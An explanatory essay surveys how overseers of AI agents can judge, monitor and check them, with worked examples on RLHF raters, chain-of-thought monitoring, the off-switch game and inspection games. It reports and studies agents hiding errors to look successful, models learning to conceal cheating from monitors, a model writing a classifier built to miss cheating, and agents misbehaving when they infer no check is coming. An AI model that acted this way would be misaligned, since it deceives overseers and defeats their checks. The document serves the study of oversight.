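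In a companion example, the problem is that successes can be silent. An agent has installed the programming language Python and may add a package called NumPy. The default settings log only errors, so a success looks the same as not trying. A success is worth 5 and a failure −1, but a detailed log reduces the value of a success to 4 because the rater doesn't want to read it. If success and failure are equally likely, an attempt is worth 2 on average with the default log and 1.5 with a detailed one. A trusting rater, who sees no message and assumes a 90% chance of a silent success, gives the silent log 4.5, so the agent learns not to bother installing NumPy. A doubtful rater, who assumes a 10% chance, gives it 0.5, so the agent learns to produce detailed logs that she doesn't want.

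All of these errors depend on the rater not knowing the agent's rule. If she knew that the agent always tries CUDA with errors hidden, she would be certain that a silent log meant failure. Her average score for the rule would then equal its value, 3. Lang and colleagues show that the gap between score and value disappears for any rater who knows the rule exactly and reasons perfectly about the environment, although they call this case unrealistic.

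### Correcting for what the rater believes

Lang and colleagues propose giving the algorithm the rater's beliefs about what happened behind each log. It can then search for values that would lead someone with those beliefs to make her choices. In the NumPy example, the trusting rater scores the silent log 4.5 points above Python alone, whose value the algorithm can find from other, unambiguous logs. If the algorithm is told that she considers a quiet success 90% likely, it can divide 4.5 by 0.9 to get the success's correct value of 5. If it is wrongly given 80%, it calculates about 5.6. Lang and colleagues prove that, in general, small errors about her beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, provided her choices would determine those values if the algorithm had her exact beliefs.

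The rater's choices don't always determine her values. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. Suppose the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, and her score implies that their average value is 10. She might value both at 10, or she might value success at 0 with error messages on and 20 with them off. An agent trained on the second pair of values would expect 8 from hiding errors and −1.5 from logging them. More comparisons of the same logs would not help, because a person with either pair of values would make the same choices.

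Lang and colleagues call the set of such undetectable differences the ambiguity and write it as ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**. The set ker **B** contains every change to the values of runs that leaves all the rater's scores the same, and im **Γ** contains the changes that some assignment of rewards to individual states could produce. If zero is the only change in both sets, the rater's choices determine the value of every run up to a constant, and that constant doesn't affect which rule is best.

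Lang and colleagues tested the repair on a simulated rater in four settings, two from each example. Ordinary RLHF found the best rule in none of them, while the corrected version found it in three. In the fourth, with even odds and a suspicion of 0.5, the agent still hid its errors. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because that setting had the ambiguity too.

Lang and Forré describe a rater's beliefs through features, such as whether code is valid, simple or vulnerable to attack, because a rater of real work does not hold a probability for every possible run. In one of their examples, she rates four pieces of code that she can see in full, but doesn't notice that one contains a vulnerability. Her ratings therefore don't reflect her view of vulnerabilities, so the algorithm could infer that she likes them.

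The algorithm can solve this if she also rates a fifth piece of code, with a vulnerability that she does notice. If she values valid code at 4 and a vulnerability at −10, she rates this piece −6 and the piece with the unnoticed flaw 4. The algorithm can infer the −10 from her rating of the fifth piece and correct the other rating from 4 to −6. Lang and Forré prove that this works if weighted sums of the features she believes she saw can reproduce the real features of every possible run.

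The correction requires giving the algorithm two facts, that the flaw is there and that she missed it. A developer who knew this about each piece of code could simply tell her about the flaws. Lang and Forré suggest that a capable AI model could supply the real features, and that a version of it told to think like a typical human evaluator could supply her beliefs. They call the second step the most speculative, since a model that can imitate a person's answers may not represent the world as that person does. Their paper contains no experiments.

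### Evidence from trained models

Lang and colleagues' theorem concerns the rule that would score highest after unlimited training, and real training may not get close to that rule. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares an early and a late saved version of a model from the line that includes OpenAI's o3. The experimenters trained some copies of each version to believe that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leadership demanded honesty, and other copies to believe the reverse. The late version broke an explicit promise 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and much more often when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task. The early version's behaviour differed only slightly between the two beliefs. The same pattern appeared in a test of whether the models would falsify a log.

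This experiment varied what the grader rewarded but not what it could see, so it doesn't test the theorem directly. It does suggest that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what the model expects the grader to reward. If so, a model that expected a grader to reward apparent success would have a reason to fake success.

In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to remove the agent's advantage from looking good by adding an observer. The agent earns a reward for what an evaluator sees. A second AI model, the monitor, then reads the full record and either accuses the agent of a specific deception or reports none. A verifier checks the claim against the record. A correct accusation earns the monitor points and penalizes the agent. The monitor earns nothing for correctly reporting no deception, and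 in every other case it loses points.

In the CUDA example at even odds, hiding errors scores 1 more on average than logging them, and there is a failure to hide half the time. If the monitor always catches hidden failures, a penalty above 2 makes logging the better choice. Li and colleagues prove more generally that with a perfect verifier and a large enough penalty, the agent doesn't deceive in any equilibrium of their game. An imperfect verifier also works if its average error on any claim is less than half the points for a correct accusation and the penalties remain large enough. Accurate claims then still earn the monitor more than false ones.

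The experiments trained agents on role-playing, question answering with search, and online shopping. The method beat the strongest alternative by 26.0% at reducing deception in role-play. Task success without deception was 15.3% higher in search and 39.8% higher in shopping. The gains persisted when the monitor was notably less capable than the agent. All the models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to agents that are better at making a misleading record look innocent.

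### Seeing without understanding

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses the term informed oversight for the problem of giving an overseer enough understanding to judge what an agent does. In his example, an agent defends a computer network, and its overseer gives it a high reward when she concludes that nobody has attacked. The agent can earn the reward by stopping attacks or by undermining whatever would have revealed them. She could watch every bit that crosses the network and still not know which of these the agent had done. If the agent understands the traffic and she doesn't, a full record may protect her no better than no record.

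Christiano argues that an overseer who rejects every action she doesn't understand gives up much of what a capable agent can offer, because some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover. If she approves actions that have worked before, she is again judging by apparent results, and the agent may know why those results only looked good. An explanation from the agent may help, but it may also leave out the very fact that would show her the action is bad. Some of what the agent knows may also come from complicated patterns in its training data that no short explanation conveys.

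Christiano argues that an agent trained for approval adds a new danger, even though people often approve plans with unforeseen flaws and the overseer might have approved the agent's plan had she thought of it herself. Someone who works out a sophisticated plan usually understands why it works, whereas the agent has searched for whatever the overseer will approve. Suppose that one possible plan in a thousand has a flaw she cannot see and looks better to her than any sound plan. A plan picked at random has a 0.1% chance of being one of these. If the agent considers a thousand plans picked at random and submits the one she will like most, the chance is about 63%.

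Li and colleagues cite a finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) that resembles Christiano's example. A language model had to write instructions for a classifier that would detect cheating by AI models. The instructions looked credible, but the model had deliberately designed them to miss subtle cheating. Anyone could read them in full, but to notice the gap, a reader would have had to know which kinds of cheating they failed to cover.

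### When a watched agent plays safe

More observation can also make an agent's behaviour worse, even when the overseer understands everything she sees. The economist Andrea Prat showed how in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005). In his model, an agent receives private information about which action is right, and more able agents receive better information. The agent wants the overseer to think it able. Prat compares an overseer who sees only whether the action turned out well with one who also sees which action the agent took.

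Suppose an agent reviews software designs, 65% of which are sound, and approves or rejects each. Half of such agents are able and can always tell whether a design is flawed. The other half are weak and get a worrying impression of 80% of designs, sound or not. The agent doesn't know which kind it is. When it gets a worrying impression, the design is flawed with probability 0.55, so the agent should reject it.

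If the overseer learns only whether each decision was right, the agent does reject. A right decision raises her estimate of the chance that the agent is able from 50% to 71%, and a wrong one lowers it to zero, so the agent tries to be right. Agents are right 70.5% of the time on average.

Now suppose she also sees the decision. Able agents approve 65% of designs, while weak agents approve only 20% if they follow their impressions, so she treats approval as a sign of ability. A correct approval raises her estimate to 83%, but a correct rejection raises it only to 56%. After a worrying impression, the agent can expect an estimate of about 0.55 × 56% = 30% if it rejects and 0.45 × 83% = 38% if it approves. It therefore approves, and following its impressions is no longer an equilibrium. In the new equilibrium, both able and weak agents approve every design, so they are right only 65% of the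 time and the overseer can no longer learn anything about their ability.

This is compatible with the informativeness principle, under which an extra signal about the agent's action can only help. That principle assumes that the overseer commits in advance to how she will use the signal, so she could reward correct decisions and ignore which decisions they were. The principal in Prat's model makes no such commitment, and she can't help drawing conclusions about the agent from what she sees.

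The premise that the agent cares about its reputation fits some AI arrangements better than others. A deployed model with fixed parameters gains nothing in later training from impressing a user, unless the user's rating goes back to the developer. An overseer can also test an AI on thousands of problems with known answers, which leaves less to infer from any single decision. The effect is more plausible where raters reward each step for looking competent. Training could then favour the step raters expect over the one the model's information supports, even if the model does not care about its reputation. An automatic grader that checks only whether the final decision was correct avoids the problem, because it applies the same rule to every decision.

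### When the overseer knows the excuse

Jacques Crémer's *Arm's Length Relationships* (1995) gives a different reason for a principal to prefer knowing less. The threat of dismissal after a bad result can make an agent work harder. But a principal who can find out that the agent is able despite the bad result will want to keep it. The agent can foresee this, so the threat is no longer effective.

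Suppose an agent does one task, and the overseer then decides whether to keep it for another or replace it without loss. Taking care lowers the agent's payoff by 1, and being kept raises it by 3. Half of all agents are able, and nobody knows at first which ones.

| | Success with care | Success without care |
|---|---|---|
| Able agent | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Weak agent | 0.7 | 0.3 |

If the overseer sees only the result, she will replace an agent that fails. If she expects the agent to take care, a failure lowers her estimate of the chance that it is able from 50% to 25%, so a new agent is more likely to be able. Taking care raises the agent's chance of being kept from 40% to 80%, averaged over the two kinds of agent, able and not able. That gain is worth 1.2 to the agent, so it takes care.

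If she can instead discover the agent's ability before deciding whether to keep it, she keeps able agents and replaces weak ones whatever the result of the first task. Care no longer affects whether the agent stays, so the agent stops taking care, and the chance of success on the first task falls from 0.8 to 0.4. If success is worth 10, she loses 4 on average. Knowing the agent's ability helps her choose an agent for the second task, but this gains her only 0.4.

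As in Prat's model, the damage depends on the overseer's inability to commit. If she could commit to replacing every agent that fails, knowing an agent's ability would do no harm. AI developers can often make this kind of commitment in training, where a program assigns a low reward to a failed attempt whatever the reason for the failure. Crémer's argument fits better where a person decides after a failure whether an agent keeps its permissions. Even then, the agent must behave as though continued use matters to it, and its effort must be able to affect the decision. If the developer has already measured the model's ability, choosing not to investigate one failure won't restore the threat of replacement.

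### Keeping written reasoning from the graders

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act or answer. This text, called a chain of thought, can reveal misconduct that doesn't show in the final answer, such as a plan to make a test pass without fixing the bug. An overseer can have a monitor read it and raise an alarm, or have a grader read it and change the model's reward. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes a practice of withholding the reasoning from graders so that it stays useful to monitors.

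The argument for this practice is the same as the argument about logs. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of tasks and its reasoning mentions the cheating 90% of the time. A monitor that reads the reasoning then finds cheating on 9% of tasks. If a grader starts to penalise reasoning that mentions cheating, the model can avoid the penalty by cheating less or by mentioning it less. If it still cheats on 10% of tasks but mentions it only 10% of the time, the monitor finds cheating on 1% of tasks. The monitor would also find about 1% if the model cheated on only 1.1% of tasks and still mentioned it 90% of the time, so an overseer who sees only the monitor's figures can't tell which happened.

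There is experimental evidence that models can learn to hide their intentions in this way. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised a model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. A little of this training reduced cheating, but after more of it the model learned to cheat without revealing the intention. An overseer who avoids penalising the reasoning therefore gives up some early improvement to preserve the reasoning as evidence of the model's intentions.

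The effect of accidental exposure is less clear. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines a case in which graders could see the reasoning of recent OpenAI models during part of the models' training. OpenAI's analysis found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, and Redwood Research mostly agreed. This is weak evidence about deliberate penalties, because a grader may see the reasoning and still base most of its score on the answer.

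Li and colleagues say that evaluators usually fail to check an agent's reasoning. If their monitor reads that reasoning, and a verified accusation lowers the agent's reward, their method puts the pressure on reasoning that OpenAI tries to avoid. They would answer that the monitor keeps learning as the agent changes, but it can learn only from the record, which contains less evidence if the agent has stopped writing down its intentions.

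Hiding the reasoning from automatic graders also doesn't fully shield it from training pressure. The same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, so training it to give answers that admit nothing might make its reasoning less candid too. And if developers change the training until a monitor stops reporting cheating, they apply that pressure themselves, through the kind of selection Bergemann and colleagues describe.

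## What the AI learns from seeing the overseer's choices

The raters in RLHF make their choices during training. An AI can also learn from its overseer's choices while the two work together, if it can see them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the first assistance game to study this. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the AI infers a person's goals from her behaviour, on the assumption that she acts as if nobody were watching. In the cooperative version (CIRL), she knows that the AI is learning from her and can take that into account.

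In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the overseer learns at the start a value θ that describes what she wants. The AI knows only how likely each θ is. In every round, both see the state of the world and choose their actions at the same time. Each then sees what the other did, and both get the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. The AI doesn't see the reward.

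In the paper's example, the overseer and the AI make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The overseer first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The AI then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose the overseer simply makes the items she values most. If the AI sees two staples, it concludes that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples. The items they make are worth a total of 69 on average. If the AI can see neither what she made nor the pile afterwards, it does best to make 50 of each, and the average total is 51.5.

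She can raise the average a little further by teaching. When θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1. But two staples would lead the AI to make 90 staples, worth 45.9, while one of each would lead it to make 50 of each, worth 50. So she gives up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later. In the best equilibrium, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55). This raises the average to 69.27, just below the 69.28 possible if the AI knew θ exactly.

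Teaching matters more when one demonstration has to convey several preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a person steering a robot around a grid with several areas of different value. A person who wanted only the highest reward went straight to the better of two good areas and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A person who wanted to teach the robot visited both. Across 500 random sets of preferences, the robot performed better after the teaching demonstrations than after the reward-seeking ones.

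### Why a belief can stand in for the history

Each time the AI sees the overseer act, it can update its belief about θ by multiplying the probability of each θ by the chance that someone with that θ would have acted that way, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal policy pair depends on the history only through the current state and this belief, so the AI doesn't need to keep the rest of the history.

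The proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees what the overseer and the AI both see, but not θ. In each round the coordinator gives the overseer a rule that turns θ into an action, and tells the AI what to do. Because the coordinator knows the rule, the overseer's action reveals something about θ. The state already contains everything else that matters for the future, so two histories that lead to the same state and the same belief about θ call for the same instructions. The overseer has seen everything the AI has seen, so she can work out its belief and what it still needs to learn.

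*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) describes an ideal assistant that learns a user's preferences from their choices. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights without knowing how the user weighs price, duration, stops and departure time. It updates its belief about these weights after seeing the user's choice, and starts the next round with the updated belief.

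If the AI can't see the overseer's actions, the proof fails at the step where the AI updates its belief. The proof requires θ to be the overseer's only private information, but in this case only she knows her past actions too. The AI can still learn about θ from any trace her actions leave in the state, such as a pile of staples. If they leave no trace, its belief about θ doesn't change and she can't teach it.

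Even with full observation, a good policy pair can be hard to compute. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) used the fact that the overseer knows everything to reduce the computation by an exponential factor. In their larger examples, the overseer taught the AI through her actions, and the AI interpreted them as teaching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this kind of planning as still too demanding for an AI to do while acting.

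### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models when an AI would let a person switch it off, using a small assistance game. Suppose a coding agent is considering whether to delete a folder of old files. With probability 0.6 the files are clutter and deleting them is worth 10, and with probability 0.4 somebody still needs them and deleting them is worth −10. Both parties share this payoff, but only the overseer knows whether the files are needed.

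The agent can delete the folder at once, switch itself off, or propose the deletion and wait. If it waits, the overseer either allows the deletion or switches the agent off.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she allows the deletion only when it is good.

The agent therefore gains 4 by leaving its off switch alone. More generally, its incentive to wait is

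Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

where U is the value of the action and π(U) is the probability that she allows it. If she always allows good actions and stops bad ones, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks that the action could be either.

If the overseer can't tell whether anyone needs the files, her decision can't depend on it. She allows the deletion with some probability *p* either way, so waiting is worth 2*p*, which is never more than the 2 from acting.

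In between, she may know something and still make mistakes. If she judges correctly 80% of the time, waiting is worth 4, and the agent should still wait. With these payoffs, an agent that leans towards acting should wait only if she is more likely to be right about the folder than it is. An agent that is 95% sure the deletion is good expects 9 from acting, and only 8.5 from waiting for an overseer who is right 90% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the opposite danger, that a very uncertain AI would wait so readily that it would be of little use. (In all these cases the agent has no private information of its own.)

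The calculation doesn't require the agent to see her decision. She might stop the deletion by withdrawing the agent's access to the folder, and the agent might never find out. Waiting would still be worth 6, because the agent has nothing left to decide. It does need to know that she allows good deletions and stops bad ones.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to the theorem that free information never has negative value, since the agent learns from the overseer's decision whether the action is good. In a single round, however, her knowledge improves the outcome because she makes the decision herself, and it would do so even if the agent's belief never changed.

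Seeing the overseer's choice helps the AI only if the AI has a later choice to make. In the office-supplies example, the AI acts after the overseer, so it loses a great deal if it can't see what she did. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a repeated game in which the AI uses a rule to choose its action in each round based on the human's action in that round, so hiding her action would do harm in every round. In the off-switch game, the AI can't use the overseer's decision until it has another decision of its own to make.

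### A second round

Now suppose the agent finds a second folder that is a copy of the first, so deleting it has the same unknown value. Each time the agent asks, we subtract 1 from the payoff to account for the overseer's effort. The agent asks in the first round, which is worth 6 − 1 = 5.

If the AI saw the overseer's decision about the first folder, it knows whether the files are clutter. It deletes the second folder if she allowed the first deletion and leaves it alone if she didn't, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the AI didn't see her decision, it knows no more than it did at the start. Acting without asking has an expected value of 2 and asking again has an expected value of 5, so it asks.

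| | First round | Second round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the first decision | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Did not see it | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The difference of 1 is the cost of the second question. With ten copies of the folder, the totals are 59 and 50.

If each question subtracts more from the payoff, the agent may stop asking. When a question subtracts 5, an agent that will never see the answers earns 1 per round by asking and 2 by acting, so it deletes both folders without asking and earns 4. An agent that will see the first answer asks once and earns 7. In this case, the overseer's knowledge is used only if the agent will see the answer.

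The advantage also depends on how similar the two cases are. If the second folder is unrelated to the first, both agents earn 10. If the second folder has a 90% chance of having the same value as the first, and its value is otherwise drawn afresh, the agent that saw her decision earns about 10.5.

An agent belongs in the second row of the table only if it also cannot infer the decision from its effects. An agent that finds the first folder gone knows that she allowed the deletion. A coding agent that starts each session with no memory belongs in the second row unless someone keeps a record it can read. An agent that never asks has no decision to see, which matters in longer models of acting and asking such as *The Oversight Game* (2025).

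Seeing the overseer's decisions also weakens the agent's reason to wait. Once the agent is certain about the folder, it gains nothing by waiting, and if she might make a mistake the second time, it does better to act without her.

### Showing choices or stating a rule

An overseer could tell the agent her rule, which would leave it less to infer from her choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares stating a rule with showing choices in an online experiment with adults in the United States. Each participant first chose between lotteries in 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them. The experimenters gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 the 13 choices and another copy the instructions. Both copies predicted what the participant would choose in 13 new pairs. A bonus payment could depend on either copy's choices, so participants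 had a reason to write useful instructions.

The analysis covers 267 of the 296 people who finished. Ellis and Huang left out six whose instructions were uninformative and 23 who had pasted text into theirs.

| What the AI received | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

The 3-percentage-point advantage of choices is statistically significant but small, at half the improvement that instructions made over no information. Two informative choices, between lotteries on which people tend to differ, did as well on average as the written instructions. Two choices in which one lottery was plainly better brought the AI only to 68%.

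The instructions seem to have done worse because people find their preferences hard to describe. When Claude wrote a description from each person's 13 choices, another copy of Claude used it to predict 73% correctly, so a text can convey almost as much as the choices. Claude's descriptions were also more than six times as long as the participants', so the participants' may have done worse partly because less effort went into them.

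Choices had the largest advantage over instructions for people whose decisions departed from standard economic theory. For example, someone might prefer a sure prize to a larger one that is only likely, but switch when the chance of winning each shrinks by the same factor. Ellis and Huang looked for up to four such departures in each person's choices. People with none were about equally predictable from instructions and from choices. Each departure lowered accuracy by about 4.1 points for the AI given instructions and 2.6 for the AI given choices.

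Participants also had to decide whether to give their instructions or their choices to an AI that would choose for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the source that was more accurate in their case, which is not significantly better than chance. Most (82%) picked the source they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the problem was their expectations. On average, those who picked their instructions expected the instructions to do better, but their choices did. Those who picked their choices were right that the choices would do better, but greatly overestimated the difference.

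The results were similar with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But when the models received both sources and the sources pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time, so what an AI learns from a choice can depend on the model.

Lotteries may favour learning from choices over learning from instructions, because every participant faced the same kind of decision 26 times, with the odds and prizes in full view. Instructions are probably better for unusual cases with high stakes. The overseer of a coding agent can easily write "never delete customer records", but the agent might watch her for months without seeing a choice that reveals this rule.

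### When choices mislead

An AI that treats every choice its overseer makes as correct will learn her mistakes too. The usual remedy is to give the AI a model of the overseer that allows for mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a repeated game in which an overseer gives an order each round and the AI, having seen all her orders so far, decides whether to follow it. If the AI's model of her is right, acting on its best estimate of her preferences never does worse on average than always obeying, and it does better if she sometimes gives a wrong order.

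Suppose the overseer orders the same kind of job five times, and the two ways of doing it seem equally good to the AI beforehand. She asks for the first way four times and then for the second. If each order has an 80% chance of being right and her mistakes are independent, the first way is better with a probability of about 98%, so the AI should disobey the fifth order. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, the AI obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the overseer.

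But the fifth order may have had a reason that the AI's model leaves out, such as a new privacy law, and seeing more of the overseer's choices won't help if the AI can't represent that reason. Milli and colleagues found that an AI whose model omits something the overseer cares about is less obedient than it should be, while one whose model includes irrelevant considerations is more obedient. They conclude that designers should err on the side of obedience while such models remain unreliable.

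People also change their behaviour when they know that an AI is learning from it. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Participants who knew that their decisions would train an AI changed them to instil the habits they wanted it to have. Each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. In a survey reported in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), about 47% of users clearly described adjusting what they do online to influence what an algorithm shows them, and 28% said they did not. Ellis and Huang's participants also knew that an AI would receive their first 13 choices, so they may have made some of those choices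 to teach it.

CIRL predicts such behaviour. The overseer shares the AI's payoff, so she has no reason to mislead it, and it can learn more from her demonstrations than from her ordinary choices. But it must know which of the two it is seeing. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If it may, a person who is simply going somewhere takes the grass or the pavement equally often, while a person who is teaching always takes the grass. If the robot starts out undecided, sees her take the pavement and assumes that she is simply walking, it puts the chance that grass is allowed at one third. If it assumes that she is teaching, it rules grass out, which may be a mistake if she was simply walking.

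Milli and Dragan prove that, in every game with shared payoffs, an AI that mistakes ordinary choices for teaching does no better than one that mistakes teaching for ordinary choices. Their argument starts with an overseer who chooses without trying to teach and an AI that responds to her as well as possible. If she begins to teach while the AI keeps responding in the same way, the result can't get worse, because she changes her behaviour only where it helps. If instead the AI begins to treat her ordinary choices as teaching, the result can't get better, because its earlier response was already the best one.

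They then tested both kinds of AI on the paths that 60 people had taken through a simple grid. Some of these people knew that another person would learn from their path. The AI that took paths at face value did at least as well as the other AI, even with the people who were trying to teach. The formula for teaching fitted only 70% of those people better than the formula for ordinary choice did. An AI that can ask whether a choice was meant as a demonstration would not have to rely on either formula.

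*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the more basic objection that the fact that people choose something doesn't imply that an AI ought to bring about more of it. If some of a person's values can't be weighed on one scale, there may be no true θ to find. The paper credits assistance games with handling uncertainty better than other approaches, but an AI that is uncertain about θ still assumes that some θ is correct. A designer can reply that the AI only needs a good enough guide to the task, which is plausible for old files and office supplies but less so for decisions that trade one person's welfare against another's.

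The same paper warns that inferred preferences may stop applying once the AI has changed the environment. In the two-round example, an agent that saw the overseer allow the first deletion never asks about that kind of folder again. If its clean-up leads her colleagues to keep the only copies of their work in such folders, the agent will lose 10 each time it deletes one. An agent that accounts for such changes has to keep asking from time to time, losing 1 for each question.

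## Knowing the checking rule and seeing the check

In an assistance game, an AI can learn what the overseer wants by seeing her choices. But in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), it sees them only when it asks. An AI whose goals conflict with hers can use information about her choices to misbehave when she isn't looking.

Suppose a coding agent can either test its work properly or fake the test results. The overseer can check the work or accept it unread. She loses 1 if she checks, which always stops the harm, and 5 if she accepts faked results unread. The agent gains 2 if it fakes the results and she doesn't check, loses 6 if she catches it, and gets 0 if it tests properly. Each cell gives the overseer's payoff first.

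| | Agent complies | Agent misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer checks | −1, 0 | −1, −6 |
| Overseer doesn't check | 0, 0 | −5, 2 |

Game theorists call this an inspection game, and some early examples concerned arms control. Even with the same payoffs, the solution depends heavily on what each party can observe.

### One game, four solutions

Suppose neither party sees the other's choice and the overseer hasn't committed to a rule. If she never checked, the agent would always misbehave, and she would then prefer to check. If she always checked, the agent would always comply, and she would then prefer not to. So in equilibrium both must randomise, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between their two options.

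If the overseer checks with probability *p*, the agent expects 2(1 − *p*) − 6*p* = 2 − 8*p* from misbehaving. When *p* is 1/4, this equals the 0 it gets for complying. If the agent misbehaves with probability *q*, she loses 1 by checking and 5*q* on average by not checking. These are equal when *q* is 1/5, so her expected loss is then 1.

Now suppose she commits to a checking rate that the agent knows, but hides which tasks she will check. If the rate is above 1/4, misbehaving has a negative expected payoff, so the agent complies and her only loss comes from checking. At a rate of 26%, her expected loss is 0.26.

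She can't do quite as well as 0.25, because at exactly 1/4 the agent is indifferent and might misbehave every time, which would lose her 4. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) prove in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* that a best audit rate may not exist for this reason. Their agents are people who may lie to get a larger payment. In one example, half of the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for 2, an audit costs the principal 1, and an applicant caught claiming too much pays 4. The threshold is again 1/4. Just above it, everybody is honest and the principal's utility is nearly 1.88 per applicant, but at exactly 1/4 her utility could be as low as 0.25.

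If the agent knows before it acts whether it will be checked, it complies when there is a check and misbehaves when there isn't. At a checking rate of *p*, the overseer's expected loss is then *p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p*. The 26% rate that worked when the checks were hidden now gives her a loss of 3.96. Her best option is to check every time, for a loss of 1.

Finally, suppose she sees what the agent has done while she can still stop the harm, and stopping it means losing 1 instead of 5. She will then stop any misconduct. The agent can work this out, so it complies, and she loses nothing. She doesn't need to commit to this in advance, because stopping misconduct is in her interest when the time comes. But this assumes that observing the agent involves no loss. If she loses *w* by watching each task, watching everything is better than hidden random checks only when *w* is below about 0.25.

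| What the parties observe | Chance of a check | Chance of misconduct | Overseer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sees the other's choice, and she has made no commitment | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1 |
| The agent knows her committed rule but can't see the check | Just over 1/4 | 0 | About 0.25 |
| The agent sees each check before acting | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| She sees the agent's action in time to stop it | She steps in only after misconduct | 0 | 0 |

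The agent's expected payoff is 0 in all four cases, so the overseer's savings come from avoiding harm and unnecessary checks rather than from reducing the agent's payoff.

### When the agent has a hint

An agent that does not see checks directly may still have some evidence of whether they occur. For instance, it might notice that the overseer has opened fewer files than usual on a busy afternoon.

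Suppose the agent gets a hint, "check" or "no check", that is right with probability *a* in either case. The overseer needs the agent to comply even after a hint of "no check". The probability that she is checking anyway is then

*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

This has to be above 1/4, which requires *p* to be above *a*/(3 − 2*a*). If the hint is no better than a coin toss, she needs to check just over 25% of the time, as before. If it is right 70% of the time, she needs about 44%, and if it is right 90% of the time, 75%. Since she pays 1 for each check, a hint that is right 90% of the time triples her costs. (Clues that a task is a test rather than real use raise a similar problem.)

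### How far above a quarter

The 26% rule also depends on the agent knowing the rate. If the agent thinks the rate is 20%, it will misbehave and the overseer will lose 3.96. If she checks 40% of the time, the agent will still comply when its estimate is up to 15 percentage points too low, but the extra checks will lower her payoff by 0.14 per task.

*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes planning AI oversight with models in which a defender commits to a rule for random inspections and an attacker observes the rule before choosing a target. US air marshals and the Coast Guard have used such models to schedule patrols. The attackers considered in the paper are mostly people, such as workers who corrupt the human feedback used in training. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that no attacker would know the whole rule, but they consider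 it conservative to assume so, because a rule that works against a well-informed attacker should also work against a less informed one. That seems reasonable if the danger is that the attacker will find the weakest spot. In the checking game, however, the overseer wants the agent to know the checking rate, and an agent that knows less may be harder to deter.

An agent might also respond to the checking rate because of its training, without knowing the rate. Suppose that the payoffs are training rewards. At a rate of 26%, misbehaving earns 0.08 less than complying on average, but each attempt earns either 2 or −6, so it takes a great many attempts to detect the difference. At 40%, the average difference is 1.2 and, by the variance formula from the bonus example, the number of attempts needed falls by a factor of about 180. A rate just over 1/4 is enough to deter an agent that can calculate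 its expected payoff, but a developer who relies on training would want to check considerably more often.

### Harsher penalties

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply an inspection game to two AI models, a solver that may misbehave and an auditor that decides whether to check it. When neither has committed to a rule, the equilibrium is

chance of compliance = (*r*_catch − *r*_audit)/(*r*_catch + *r*_fp)

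chance of an audit = Ω/(*r*_A − *r*_M)

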